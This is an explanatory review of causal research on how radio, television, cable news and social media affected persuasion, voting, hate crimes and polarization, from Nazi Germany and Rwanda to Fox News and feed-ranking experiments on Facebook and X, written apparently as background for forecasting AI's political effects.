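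Pogroms six centuries earlier are a remote measure of what people believed in 1937, but votes for an extreme nationalist party in 1924 give a partly similar result. Radio had a larger effect where that party had done well, and typically had no effect in the quarter of places where the party had done worst. The evidence that radio backfired is weaker, because it comes mainly from the comparison based on medieval pogroms.

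Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who recognized the propaganda as false thought worse of the regime, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews. The decrease in denunciations also helps to separate two explanations of how propaganda works. Broadcasts could change people's minds, or people who already hated Jews could learn from them that nobody would punish them for acting on it. The second explanation can't account for the decrease, so the broadcasts probably changed at least some people's minds.

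In the late 1930s, one ministry controlled Germany's radio programmes and the state prosecuted people for listening to foreign stations. This looks like a clear case of what Matthews calls a converging medium, yet the same broadcasts seem to have made behaviour differ more between cities. A forecaster therefore can't assume that giving everyone the same message will make them more alike. Where the broadcasts backfired, they also violated Jun and Lee's assumption that a message never repels anyone.

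### Serbian radio in Croatia

Listeners in Croatia reacted against Serbian broadcasts that weren't meant for them. Serbia and Croatia had fought a war in the 1990s, and a decade later Serbian public radio still reached across the border. *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) compared Croatian villages that could receive it with villages that couldn't. Where reception was good, more people voted for extreme Croatian nationalists, and anti-Serb graffiti was more common. Many Croats tuned in for music and other entertainment, and also heard nationalist content. In a laboratory experiment, Croats who listened to Serbian radio also became more hostile to Serbs.

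Danning (2018) notes in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that the researchers also surveyed villagers and confirmed that many of them listened. The finding therefore doesn't depend on signal strength alone. But it is hard to express as a persuasion rate, which counts only intended effects, because no Serbian broadcaster was trying to win votes for Croatian nationalists. A forecaster who looked only at the broadcasters' aims would have missed the effect or got its direction wrong.

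### Hate radio in Rwanda

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) began broadcasting in Rwanda in July 1993. Its founders, hardliners from the Hutu majority with close ties to the government, mixed popular music and gossip with attacks on the Tutsi minority. In April 1994 someone shot down the president's plane, and Hutu extremists took over the state and organized a genocide that killed at least 500,000 people by late July. RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsis and let listeners know that the authorities wouldn't punish the killers.

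The country's hills provided a natural experiment. A ridge between a village and a transmitter can block the signal, so neighbouring villages often had different reception for reasons unrelated to politics. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative district. It covered 1,065 villages and measured participation in the genocide by the number of people later prosecuted in local courts. It also adjusted for each village's altitude and distance from the transmitter.

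By his estimate, a village with full RTLM coverage had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than one with none. But in half of the villages, RTLM's signal covered no more than about a tenth of the area, so the national effect was much smaller. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent of the total, to the station. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, made no detectable difference, which suggests that the effect came from RTLM's content rather than from radio itself.

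RTLM's broadcasts had a larger effect on organized militias, accounting for 29 percent of the prosecutions of their members. Most of this effect occurred in villages near those with reception, probably because militia members who heard the broadcasts recruited or led others nearby. The indirect effect was also larger than the direct one in the Facebook voting experiment. Yanagizawa-Drott had no records of who listened to RTLM, so his results can't be converted into a persuasion rate.

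Even 10 percent is far less than the station's reputation suggests. The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned that reputation in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, which reports a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators drawn at random from 15 prisons. About 85 percent of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their most important reason. Most said that a local official, a prominent neighbour or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. Straus also found that most of the killing took place in April, before the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts, which date from mid-May onwards.

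The survey and the village comparison conflict less than they seem to. Fifteen percent of respondents said that radio had led them to take part, and these people tended to have committed more of the violence. A man whose neighbour recruited him after listening to RTLM could truthfully say that radio had not influenced him, yet Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of radio's effect would include his participation. Straus concludes that the station emboldened some hardliners and coordinated local leaders, but he objects to the claim that it was the main cause of the genocide.

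Danning, who worked at a free-speech organization, challenges the 10 percent estimate, arguing that reception is a poor measure of listening. In the 1991 census, 34 percent of households owned a radio, while the signal data imply that only about 20 percent of people had reception. People in other African countries carried radios to work, and many Rwandans farmed on hillsides, where the signal was better. One militia member listened to RTLM on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

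These examples don't necessarily mean the estimate is too high. If people in villages without reception heard the broadcasts anyway, villages with and without reception would differ less, and the comparison would understate the station's effect. The estimate could be too high if the errors followed a pattern, for example if the terrain influenced both where people built their houses and how accurately the software predicted their reception.

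Danning also tested whether RTLM reception helped to predict prosecutions in villages not used to build the model, and found that it didn't. That lowers confidence in the estimate, but RTLM could have caused a tenth of the violence and still added little to the predictions if other causes varied much more. He cites another study that found no relationship between RTLM coverage and killing across whole communes, but comparing whole communes discards the differences within them that Yanagizawa-Drott's method relies on. An effect of around 10 percent remains plausible, but a forecaster using it as a precedent should allow for a much smaller one.

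### British monopoly and American competition

Democracies also organized radio in very different ways. In Britain the BBC had a monopoly, paid for by a licence fee on every household with a radio. Its managers decided who could address the nation and were cautious about offending the government. During the General Strike of 1926, the BBC did not let Ramsay MacDonald, the leader of the Labour opposition, broadcast. The United States had no licence fee, and hundreds of private stations competed for listeners and sold airtime to advertisers, churches and politicians.

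Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest from the Detroit area, could build an audience of millions under the American system. When CBS dropped his programme in 1931, he assembled his own network by buying time on independent stations. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in the 1932 presidential election but had turned against him by 1936, and later in the decade his broadcasts became openly antisemitic.

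*Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang 2021) uses differences in signal strength caused by terrain to estimate Coughlin's influence. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points (a raw effect, not a persuasion rate), with a larger effect in counties with more Catholics. A second comparison, based on Coughlin's change of sides, supported the result. Places with more exposure in the late 1930s were also more likely to form a branch of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization, and they bought fewer war bonds in the Second World War.

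The best-known story about the power of American radio is less well supported. On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as a series of news bulletins. The psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated in 1940 that six million people had heard it and at least a million of them had been frightened. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow later argued that newspapers had greatly exaggerated the panic. In a ratings survey that evening, only about 2 percent of respondents said they were listening to Welles.

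Each way of organizing radio carried its own risk. Under the American system, a demagogue rejected by one network could turn to other stations. A monopoly could keep such people off the air, as German radio did with the Nazis for most of the period before 1933. But when Hitler became chancellor, he took over a system that the previous government had centralized only months earlier, and his opponents had no stations of their own.

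## Television, from three networks to cable

NBC, CBS and ABC began as radio networks and went on to dominate American television. For about thirty years most viewers had little else to watch. Cable companies then added dozens and later hundreds of channels, which people still watched at home on much the same sets. Network television and cable are therefore better treated as two cases than as one. Comparing them gives some idea of the effect of having more channels, although American politics also changed for other reasons in the same decades.

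### Why three competitors broadcast the same news

The networks made their money by selling large audiences to advertisers. A newscast with a strong slant would have pleased some viewers and sent the rest to the other two networks. As Matthews points out, being different is profitable when a channel has dozens of rivals, but not when it has two. A network needed something like a third of all viewers, so a slant that repelled nine in ten would have ruined it, while a cable channel could survive on the remaining tenth. Fox News became the highest-rated cable news channel with about two million prime-time viewers, or 0.7 percent of the population, according to the political scientist Markus Prior's review *Media and Political Polarization* (2013).

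Regulation also encouraged similar newscasts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed few stations, with an average of three per market in 1965, and required stations to air contrasting views on controversial issues. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky writes that people's choice of newscast hardly mattered, because all three networks gave basically the same news in a similar format.

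The broadcast networks' newscasts have stayed alike even though the number of channels has grown. CSSLab's *How cable news has diverged from broadcast news* describes a University of Pennsylvania study of more than 13.4 million news and opinion segments aired between 2012 and 2022. ABC, CBS and NBC continued to cover similar topics in similar language, while CNN, Fox News and MSNBC moved away from the networks and from each other. Many households could watch all six, so the number of channels can't fully explain a newscast's choice of topics and language. The kind of audience its owner wants probably matters too.

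### How many people watched

By 1960, 87 percent of American households had a television, and they watched for an average of five and a half hours a day. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the sets in use at the dinner hour were showing one of the three networks' newscasts, and by the mid-1970s that share had fallen to 75 percent. Matthews takes these numbers from a history of television news by Charles Ponce de Leon.

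They leave out households with the television off. Prior (2014), in *Conditions for Political Accountability in a High-Choice Media Environment*, counts all households and puts the highest yearly average for the three newscasts combined at 38 percent, in 1980. Even at the peak, then, more than 60 percent of households watched none of them on a typical evening. By 2004 the figure had fallen to 18.5 percent.

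Cable concentrated news viewing in fewer homes, but Americans did not watch less news in total. At the 1980 peak, the average household watched 11.4 minutes of the evening newscasts per weekday. In 2004, it watched 20.2 minutes a day of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC combined, because a small audience watched those channels around the clock.

The early evening newscasts were also short, running fifteen minutes on NBC and CBS until 1963 and on ABC until 1967. The full text of a 1950s newscast would have filled three columns on the front page of *The New York Times*.

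### Congress after television arrived

Television reached some counties more than ten years before others, partly by accident. The government banned new stations during the Second World War, and the FCC stopped issuing licences between 1948 and 1952 while it worked out how to prevent interference. In their working paper *Media and Polarization* (2010), the economists Campante and Hojman used these delays as a natural experiment. They scored each county by its House member's ideology, calculated from roll-call votes, and measured how far that score was from the average for all counties. They then compared how this distance changed in counties with and without television in the same region.

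Each year of television moved a county's representative about 0.0055 closer to the average, on a scale that runs roughly from −1 to 1. Over twenty years that would add up to 0.11, or about one standard deviation, but this is an extrapolation, since the gaps between when counties got television were all much shorter than twenty years.

Campante and Hojman consider two explanations. The first is that television offered less variety than newspapers and local radio, so it could have made viewers' opinions more similar, and politicians would have followed. Fewer people would then vote, because the candidates would differ less. The second is that television was easier to follow than a newspaper, so it could have drawn people who were more moderate and less interested in politics to the polls, which would raise turnout.

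They found some evidence for both. Turnout rose where few homes had owned a radio and fell where most had. But representatives moderated their positions most in the richest and best-educated counties, where television is least likely to have created new voters, so the researchers favour the first explanation. Evidence from radio in the 1930s also fits that explanation. Areas with more exposure to network-affiliated stations had less polarized representatives, while exposure to independent stations made no detectable difference. The radio evidence is weaker, because the locations of network affiliates were not accidental.

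The published version, *Media and Polarization* (2013), also concludes that broadcast television made representatives less extreme. Neither version directly measures whether voters' beliefs became more alike or whether Democrats and Republicans disliked each other less.

### Lower turnout and less local news

Campante and Hojman borrowed their method from Gentzkow (2006), *Television and Voter Turnout*. The economist Matthew Gentzkow used the fact that a city's stations also reached the countryside around it. Newton County, Indiana, had no urban population but received television early because it was near Chicago. He could compare counties like it with similar rural counties too far from a big city to get a signal.

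Television lowered turnout in midterm congressional elections by about 2 percentage points per decade. The estimated effect in presidential years was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Outside the South, midterm turnout fell by 11 points after the 1950s. Gentzkow attributes about half of that fall to television in his preferred calculation, and between 4.1 and 9.5 points in his alternative calculations.

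He suggests that television drew people away from media with more political news. In 1950 and 1955, network radio scheduled about seven times as much news as network television. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates, especially those running for Congress. Newspapers may have made this worse by changing what they printed. In *Media Competition and News Diets*, Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson developed a model in which competition from national television news can lead local papers to provide less local news.

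Television's effect on turnout depended on what stations broadcast. In Canada, where regulators kept public and private broadcasters out of each other's markets, economists found that the amount of local information on television explained whether political engagement rose or fell. American network news gave voters in different states similar coverage of national politics, but many of them knew less about the candidates in their own district.

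### What the consensus left out

The networks relied heavily on official sources, such as politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for important organizations. Ponce de Leon, whom Matthews quotes, writes that this created an illusion that everyone important held views within a narrow range. Viewers learned to be suspicious of opinions outside that range.

Journalists who stepped outside that range took a risk. In 1961 CBS dismissed correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. Within a few years, views like his had become acceptable on the air because opinion in the country and in newsrooms had changed. Walter Cronkite's broadcast against the Vietnam War is famous partly because such broadcasts were rare.

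Because the newscasts relied on the same officials, they were also a poor check on each other. If the government misled reporters about a war, someone who switched from CBS to NBC would probably hear the same mistake again. As in the town with one radio station, the errors would not cancel out.

### How cable changed who watched and voted

Prior's explanation of cable's effects starts with people who had little interest in watching the news. *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) cites a study from the early 1970s in which 40 percent of respondents said they watched programmes because they came on the channel they already had on or because someone else wanted to see them. Such people often ended up watching the news at the dinner hour. They learned something about politics from it, and some of them voted as a result.

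Cable let people who were less interested in news watch a film or a ball game instead. They then learned less and voted less often, while people who liked news could watch more of it. Because those who stopped voting were also less partisan, the remaining voters were more partisan on average, even if nobody had changed their mind. A hypothetical town of 50 partisans and 50 moderates illustrates this.

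| | Three networks | Cable |
|---|---|---|
| Partisans who vote | 40 | 42 |
| Moderates who vote | 30 | 18 |
| Turnout | 70% | 60% |
| Partisans as a share of voters | 57% | 70% |

The timing supports this account. Prior found that as cable spread through a media market, people there became more likely to vote for the same party for president and the House. This pattern appeared in the 1970s, when cable systems carried no news channels, and was stronger in the 1980s, before Fox News and MSNBC launched in 1996. He blames "not Fox News, but ESPN, HBO, and other early cable channels".

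Prior also surveyed 2,358 Americans in 2002, asking them to rank types of programme and testing their political knowledge, and interviewed most of them again a year later. Among people with neither cable nor internet access, liking news made little difference to what they knew. Among those with both, the people who liked news most knew roughly 27 percent more than those who disliked it. The gap in voting widened too. For people who ranked news among their three favourite genres, having cable and the internet raised the estimated chance of voting from about 65 to 82 percent. For people who were indifferent to news or disliked it, the chance fell from about 69 to 64 percent. Prior adjusted for people's earlier political knowledge and voting, but he didn't assign cable at random.

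Prior's claim that network news brought people to the polls and Gentzkow's finding that television reduced turnout could both be true, because they rest on different comparisons. Gentzkow compares television with the newspapers and radio it displaced, while Prior compares network television with cable. Television could have reduced turnout when it arrived, and cable could have reduced it again among people who had still been getting some news. A forecast of a new medium's effects also depends on what people would otherwise be reading or watching.

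### Fox News and slanted cable

Slanted news could also have had an effect separate from Prior's mechanism, which doesn't require slant. Fox News spread unevenly after its launch, because each local cable company decided whether to carry it. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband offered it in 32.5 percent of the towns it served, while Adelphia, which signed a deal later, offered it in 7.5 percent. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared voting in 9,256 towns with and without the channel.

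Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points more in towns that had Fox News than in towns that didn't. Voting in the two groups of towns had not been diverging before the channel existed. Republicans also gained in Senate races that Fox barely covered, which suggests that viewers' general outlook had shifted. The persuasion rate is 3 to 8 percent if viewers include anyone who watched in the past week, and 11 to 28 percent if they include only people who watched for at least half an hour at a stretch.

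Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40 percent of the towns in the comparison group actually had Fox News in 2000. With better data, the estimated effect was still positive, at 0.26 to 0.36 points. They also devised a method for later years, when almost every cable system carried the channel. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, and Fox's number varied from place to place, largely because of when each system had room to add it. A typical drop in its number led people to watch 2.5 more minutes a week, and those extra minutes raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among the viewers affected. Fox's number on cable did not predict how an area had voted in 1996, or the amount of Fox watched by its satellite subscribers, who all had the same national line-up.

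Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of viewing and voting, which estimates that without Fox News on cable, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The 2008 figure is hard to accept. Prior told Princeton Alumni Weekly that partisan channels reach only 10 or 15 percent of voters. If so, Fox would have had to change the votes of at least four in ten of the people it reached. Either many more people watched at least occasionally, or the model overstates the effect.

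The same model suggests that cable news increased public polarization by about as much as it rose in surveys over the decade, though both increases were fairly small. It also suggests that Fox would have attracted more viewers with a more centrist slant. If that is right, competition for viewers doesn't fully explain the channel's politics, and a forecaster also needs to know what its owners wanted. MSNBC had no obvious slant for its first ten years and moved left only when it changed its business strategy around 2006.

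The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the effect of slant with a randomized experiment. In September 2020 they paid some regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week. By the end of the month, these viewers knew more about topics that CNN had covered heavily, including the pandemic, and had moderated some of their opinions. Most of the changes had faded two months later, after the payments had stopped and the viewers had largely gone back to their old habits. Even committed partisans could learn from the other side's channel, but few would have chosen to watch it. The fading could mean that a month of CNN has little lasting effect, or that Fox News persuaded its viewers again.

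### Entertainment and politics in Italy

In the early 1980s, the Italian businessman Silvio Berlusconi expanded a private television network, Mediaset, that broadcast almost nothing but entertainment. Some municipalities could receive it before 1985, and all could by 1990. Berlusconi entered politics in 1994. Economists found that his party did about one percentage point better in places that had received Mediaset early, and that this advantage lasted through five elections, until 2008.

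In 2013 the advantage disappeared, but the same places gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo. The two parties had different ideologies but a similar populist style, so loyalty to the channels' owner doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The economists also found that people who had grown up with early access to Mediaset had weaker cognitive skills and were less civically engaged as adults.

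Someone who searched Mediaset's programmes for political bias in 1984 would have found almost no basis for a forecast. The effect came from people watching these programmes instead of something else, as in Prior's account of cable, and it took about ten years to show up in an election.

### Did television create the mid-century consensus?

Television started neither the convergence of the parties in the House nor their later polarization, though it could have strengthened both. The distance between the parties shrank from the 1920s to the 1960s, but most of the change came before the 1940s, when hardly anyone owned a television. The parties began to move apart again in the 1970s, before the audience for network news peaked in 1980. *Why you shouldn't blame polarization on partisan news* (Arceneaux, 2014) similarly notes that partisan channels appeared well after Congress had begun to polarize.

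Other causes fit the dates at least as well. Immigration and economic inequality were low in the middle of the century and rose later. The Democratic Party also contained many Southern conservatives, so the parties overlapped in Congress regardless of what people watched on television. Those conservatives began to leave the party after the civil rights laws of the 1960s.

These national changes don't explain why representatives moderated sooner in counties that got television sooner. Campante and Hojman's result also holds without the South or the war years. They conclude that broadcasting probably amplified a trend that had other causes. A forecaster who uses network television as a precedent should therefore expect a smaller effect if the new medium arrives when politics is already becoming more polarized.

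The evidence that television united the public is weaker still. The networks' share of the dinner-hour audience peaked during a decade of riots, assassinations and mass protests against the Vietnam War. Cable's effect on public opinion is also easy to exaggerate. In his 2013 review, Prior found that Americans voted in more partisan ways than before, but that most still held moderate views on the issues. He suggests that they chose less moderate candidates because moderate ones weren't available. Over the same period, however, supporters of each party came to dislike the other party more.

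The same coverage can also polarise viewers, as Nazi radio seems to have polarised its listeners. When French television devoted more of its news to immigration, people with moderately favourable or hostile views of immigrants came to hold those views strongly.

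## Social media and polarization

Cable gave Americans more channels, but few viewers could broadcast anything themselves. On social media anyone can publish, and on most platforms an algorithm chooses which posts each user sees first. Many people believe this combination has turned Americans against each other, though researchers still disagree about whether it has. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, quoted in *The Case Against Social Media is Weaker Than You Think*, has argued that the platforms "dissolved the mortar of trust" that held the country together. Writers who expect AI to divide people often start from the belief that social media already has, since it is the most recent precedent and the only one most of their readers remember arriving.

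### Trends by age and country

Political polarization has grown more among older Americans, who use the internet less, than among younger ones, which suggests that the internet isn't the main cause. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, combined eight existing measures into an index for American adults. The index, and all but one of the eight measures, rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they put the rise among the old at about twice the rise among young adults. The timing doesn't fit that explanation well either. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Study challenges internet use, political polarization link* (2017), Boxell saw a consistent upward trend from 1972 onwards, decades before most Americans went online.

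This pattern is hard to explain by what individual users saw on social media. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 percent of the young and 20 percent of the old use social media, and that polarization rises by 1 point among the young and 2 points among the old. If only users had changed, polarization would have risen by 1.25 points among young users and 10 points among old users, so social media would have to affect old users eight times as strongly as young users.

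But old people could also have become polarized indirectly. A politician who takes a harder line to please followers online also appears on television, where people who have never used Facebook can see them. In their Cato Institute brief, Boxell and colleagues accept that this could happen, but argue that such spillovers, and differences in how strongly the internet affects each age group, would have to be quite large for the internet to be the main driver of polarization. Their method can't measure the spillovers directly, because an effect that reaches everyone equally leaves no difference between age groups.

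In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro tracked affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards other parties, in twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. It rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries and fell in six. NBER's *Affective Polarization in the Wealthy, Democratic World* gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered nine countries. Between the late 1970s and 2016, the gap grew by almost 70 percent in the United States and shrank by more than 35 percent in Germany. Internet access spread faster in the countries where polarization fell.

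This is strong evidence against the idea that the internet polarizes every country enough to outweigh everything else. It is weaker evidence about the United States, where social media could have made an existing problem worse. Social media also became common only in the last ten years or so of the four-decade period, so some of Germany's decline may have come before Facebook existed. *Will AI Revive the Centre* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, argues that social media may have amplified American polarization but didn't cause it, which is close to what Campante and Hojman concluded about broadcasting and the earlier convergence.

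### Paying people to leave

An experiment can separate the effect of a platform from the habits of the people who use it. Before the 2018 midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a month. The sample was 2,844 people, according to NDTV's *36,000 People Quit Social Media for Six Weeks*. Those who left, Democrats and Republicans alike, moved closer to the centre on political issues, but their dislike of the other party didn't fall detectably. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media* reports that the largest change was in the news they saw, less of which helped them understand their own party's view better than the other's.

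Academics then ran a much larger trial with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, before the 2020 presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid more than a quarter of them to leave for six weeks, as Reason (2025) reports. The control group left for the first week only. This time the effects on issue and affective polarization were close to zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the standard of proof the researchers had set in advance.

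Nobody has established why the two trials' results differ. The 2018 trial was smaller, so chance could have affected its result more. In 2020, a presidential election and a pandemic also filled other media with politics, so people who left Facebook would have found it hard to avoid.

Researchers have run similar trials elsewhere. *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* describes one in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where people left Facebook for a week around the 2019 commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) describes another, run during the 2022 French presidential election. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* covers Brazil, India and South Africa, where researchers paid people to spend the four weeks before an election either avoiding pictures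 and videos on WhatsApp or using it for no more than ten minutes a day.

| Trial | Effect on news knowledge | Effect on polarization or group attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2018 | lower | closer on issues, no clear change in dislike |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | lower | worse opinion of other ethnic groups |
| US, 2020 | lower for general news, no clear change overall | close to zero |
| France, 2022 | lower | no overall effect |
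| Brazil, India and South Africa | kept up less with political news | no change in political attitudes |

The results in the middle column are fairly consistent. People who give up a platform tend to know less about the news, though in some trials they also see or believe less misinformation. The results in the last column show no consistent pattern. The Bosnian result contradicted the researchers' prediction and seems to have depended on how ethnically mixed people's home towns were. A forecaster could use these trials to estimate a rough base rate for news knowledge, but not for polarization.

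*Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a plan to pay people in 23 countries to cut their social media use for two weeks, and to test whether a country's income, inequality or level of democracy changes the result. A larger sample of countries would help with the disagreements in the table, but the trial would still miss any effect of mass adoption, which was Felton's objection to trials of individuals.

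### Changing the feed

Other experiments kept people on the platform but changed what they saw. For three months around the 2020 election, academics working with Meta gave some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. In two separate Facebook trials, they removed reshared posts or cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. People's feeds changed a great deal. The chronological feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. But *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) counts all three trials as null results for polarization.

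These results have two weaknesses. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Science* that Meta made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed. The control group therefore saw less of it than usual. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the work without Meta's help, and Tucker and Allen (2025) observe in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that platforms rarely give it.

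The other weakness concerns the direction of the change, as an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) showed. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and one ranked by its algorithm. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use one or the other, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25.2 percent called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on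 opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm showed people accounts that they then chose to follow, especially those of conservative activists. People who later switch to the chronological feed still see posts from those accounts. If so, the 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched algorithms off, could have missed an effect that had already happened. But only 24 percent of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study had been using the chronological feed. They had to select it themselves, and they may have reacted differently for reasons the researchers couldn't measure.

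For the Trump investigations, dividing the 5.5-point effect by the roughly 80 percent of people who would not otherwise have held this opinion gives a rough persuasion rate of about 7 percent. The rate would be somewhat higher after allowing for people who didn't stick to their assigned feed. The unadjusted rate is within the 3 to 8 percent range that DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated for people who had watched Fox News in the past week, although their rate is for votes rather than an opinion.

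Neither switch changed affective polarization. X's algorithm may still have increased issue polarization, because Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift in opinions, while Democrats hardly moved. However, Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to compare the parties reliably.

### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

Two further experiments did change affective polarization, by altering the content of the feed more precisely. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on X without the company's involvement. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four counted as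 hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants. After a week with far fewer hostile posts, people rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100. After a week with more hostile posts, people rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each change equals about three years of the long-term American trend. But the estimates are imprecise, and the first is compatible with anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The experiment also included only people whose feeds were at least 5 percent political, so the effect on a typical user is probably smaller.

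Stray and colleagues ran a longer test on X, Facebook and Reddit, from before the 2024 election until early 2025. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives, chosen partly through a competition among researchers. One ranked posts that showed compassion or curiosity higher and insults and outrage lower. Another added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics. Among 9,386 users, the alternatives together reduced the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, empathy towards the other side or support for political violence.

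They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the extension didn't work on phones and because politicians and journalists might post differently if outrage got them less attention. That is plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test it.

Both experiments show that the content of a feed affects how people feel about their political opponents. They don't show that the platforms' ordinary algorithms have raised polarization, because they compared ordinary feeds with feeds that researchers had made more or less hostile. A less hostile feed could reduce polarization even if the ordinary algorithm had never increased it. Measuring the algorithms' effect requires comparing them with a chronological feed or with no platform at all, and those comparisons have mostly found little or no change in affective polarization.

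### Hate crimes and trust in government

Experiments last for weeks and measure average attitudes, so they can miss slow changes and rare but serious ones. Natural experiments can capture some of these changes. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany from 2015 to early 2017. In weeks when many posts on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany, a right-wing party, mentioned refugees, attacks increased more in towns where more people used the page.

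News about refugees could have caused both the posts and the attacks. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at weeks when outages cut people off from the internet or Facebook, and found that the link between posts and attacks largely disappeared. This makes it likely that Facebook helped spread the hostility that led to violence. But very few people attack refugees, so the number of attacks could rise while the average German's opinion stayed the same.

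*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) uses an accident in the history of VK, Russia's largest social network, to study how social media affects hate crime. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, had studied at Saint Petersburg State University, and many of the first users were students there. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years later had more VK users. Ethnic hate crimes increased in those cities, but only where a nationalist party had been popular before VK existed. Adena and colleagues found much the same for Nazi radio, which had its largest effects in places with a history of antisemitism.

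It can be hard to judge social media's effect in a single country without an accident of this kind. Many people blamed Facebook for the violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. IGCC's *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* reports that Facebook users there were not more intolerant than other people. But they were younger, more urban and better educated, so they might have been even more tolerant without Facebook. A better argument in the same article is that the army carried out most of the violence and had mounted similar campaigns in 1978 and 1991–92.

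*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) used the widest natural experiment, the spread of fast mobile internet. It combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. As coverage expanded in a region, people's approval of their government fell. This happened only where the government didn't censor the internet, and the effect was larger where it censored the traditional press. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, while other opposition parties did not.

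Guriev and colleagues also found that when corruption came to light, people in regions with 3G were more likely to notice it. Some of them lost trust in government because their beliefs had become more accurate, so the fall in trust was not entirely a harm. The study measures access to the mobile internet as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from social media.

### Different outcomes in different political systems

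*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) groups 496 studies by outcome. Digital media tended to accompany higher political participation and more consumption of political information, and these benefits appeared mostly in autocracies and new democracies. It also tended to accompany lower political trust, more support for populists and more polarization, especially in established democracies.

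Most of the 496 studies in the review are correlational, so even a majority that agree may share the same flaw. The review is still useful for choosing a reference class because it shows how much the findings depend on the outcome and the type of democracy studied. Two forecasters could both use social media as the precedent and reach opposite conclusions about whether AI will be good for democracy, if one is forecasting participation in a new democracy and the other is forecasting polarization in an established one.

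### Rewarding conflict or removing gatekeepers

Even if social media contributed to polarization, at least in some countries, a forecaster would need to know why before applying the lesson to another medium. The usual explanation is that platforms earn money from attention, so their algorithms promote whatever people react to, and people react to conflict.

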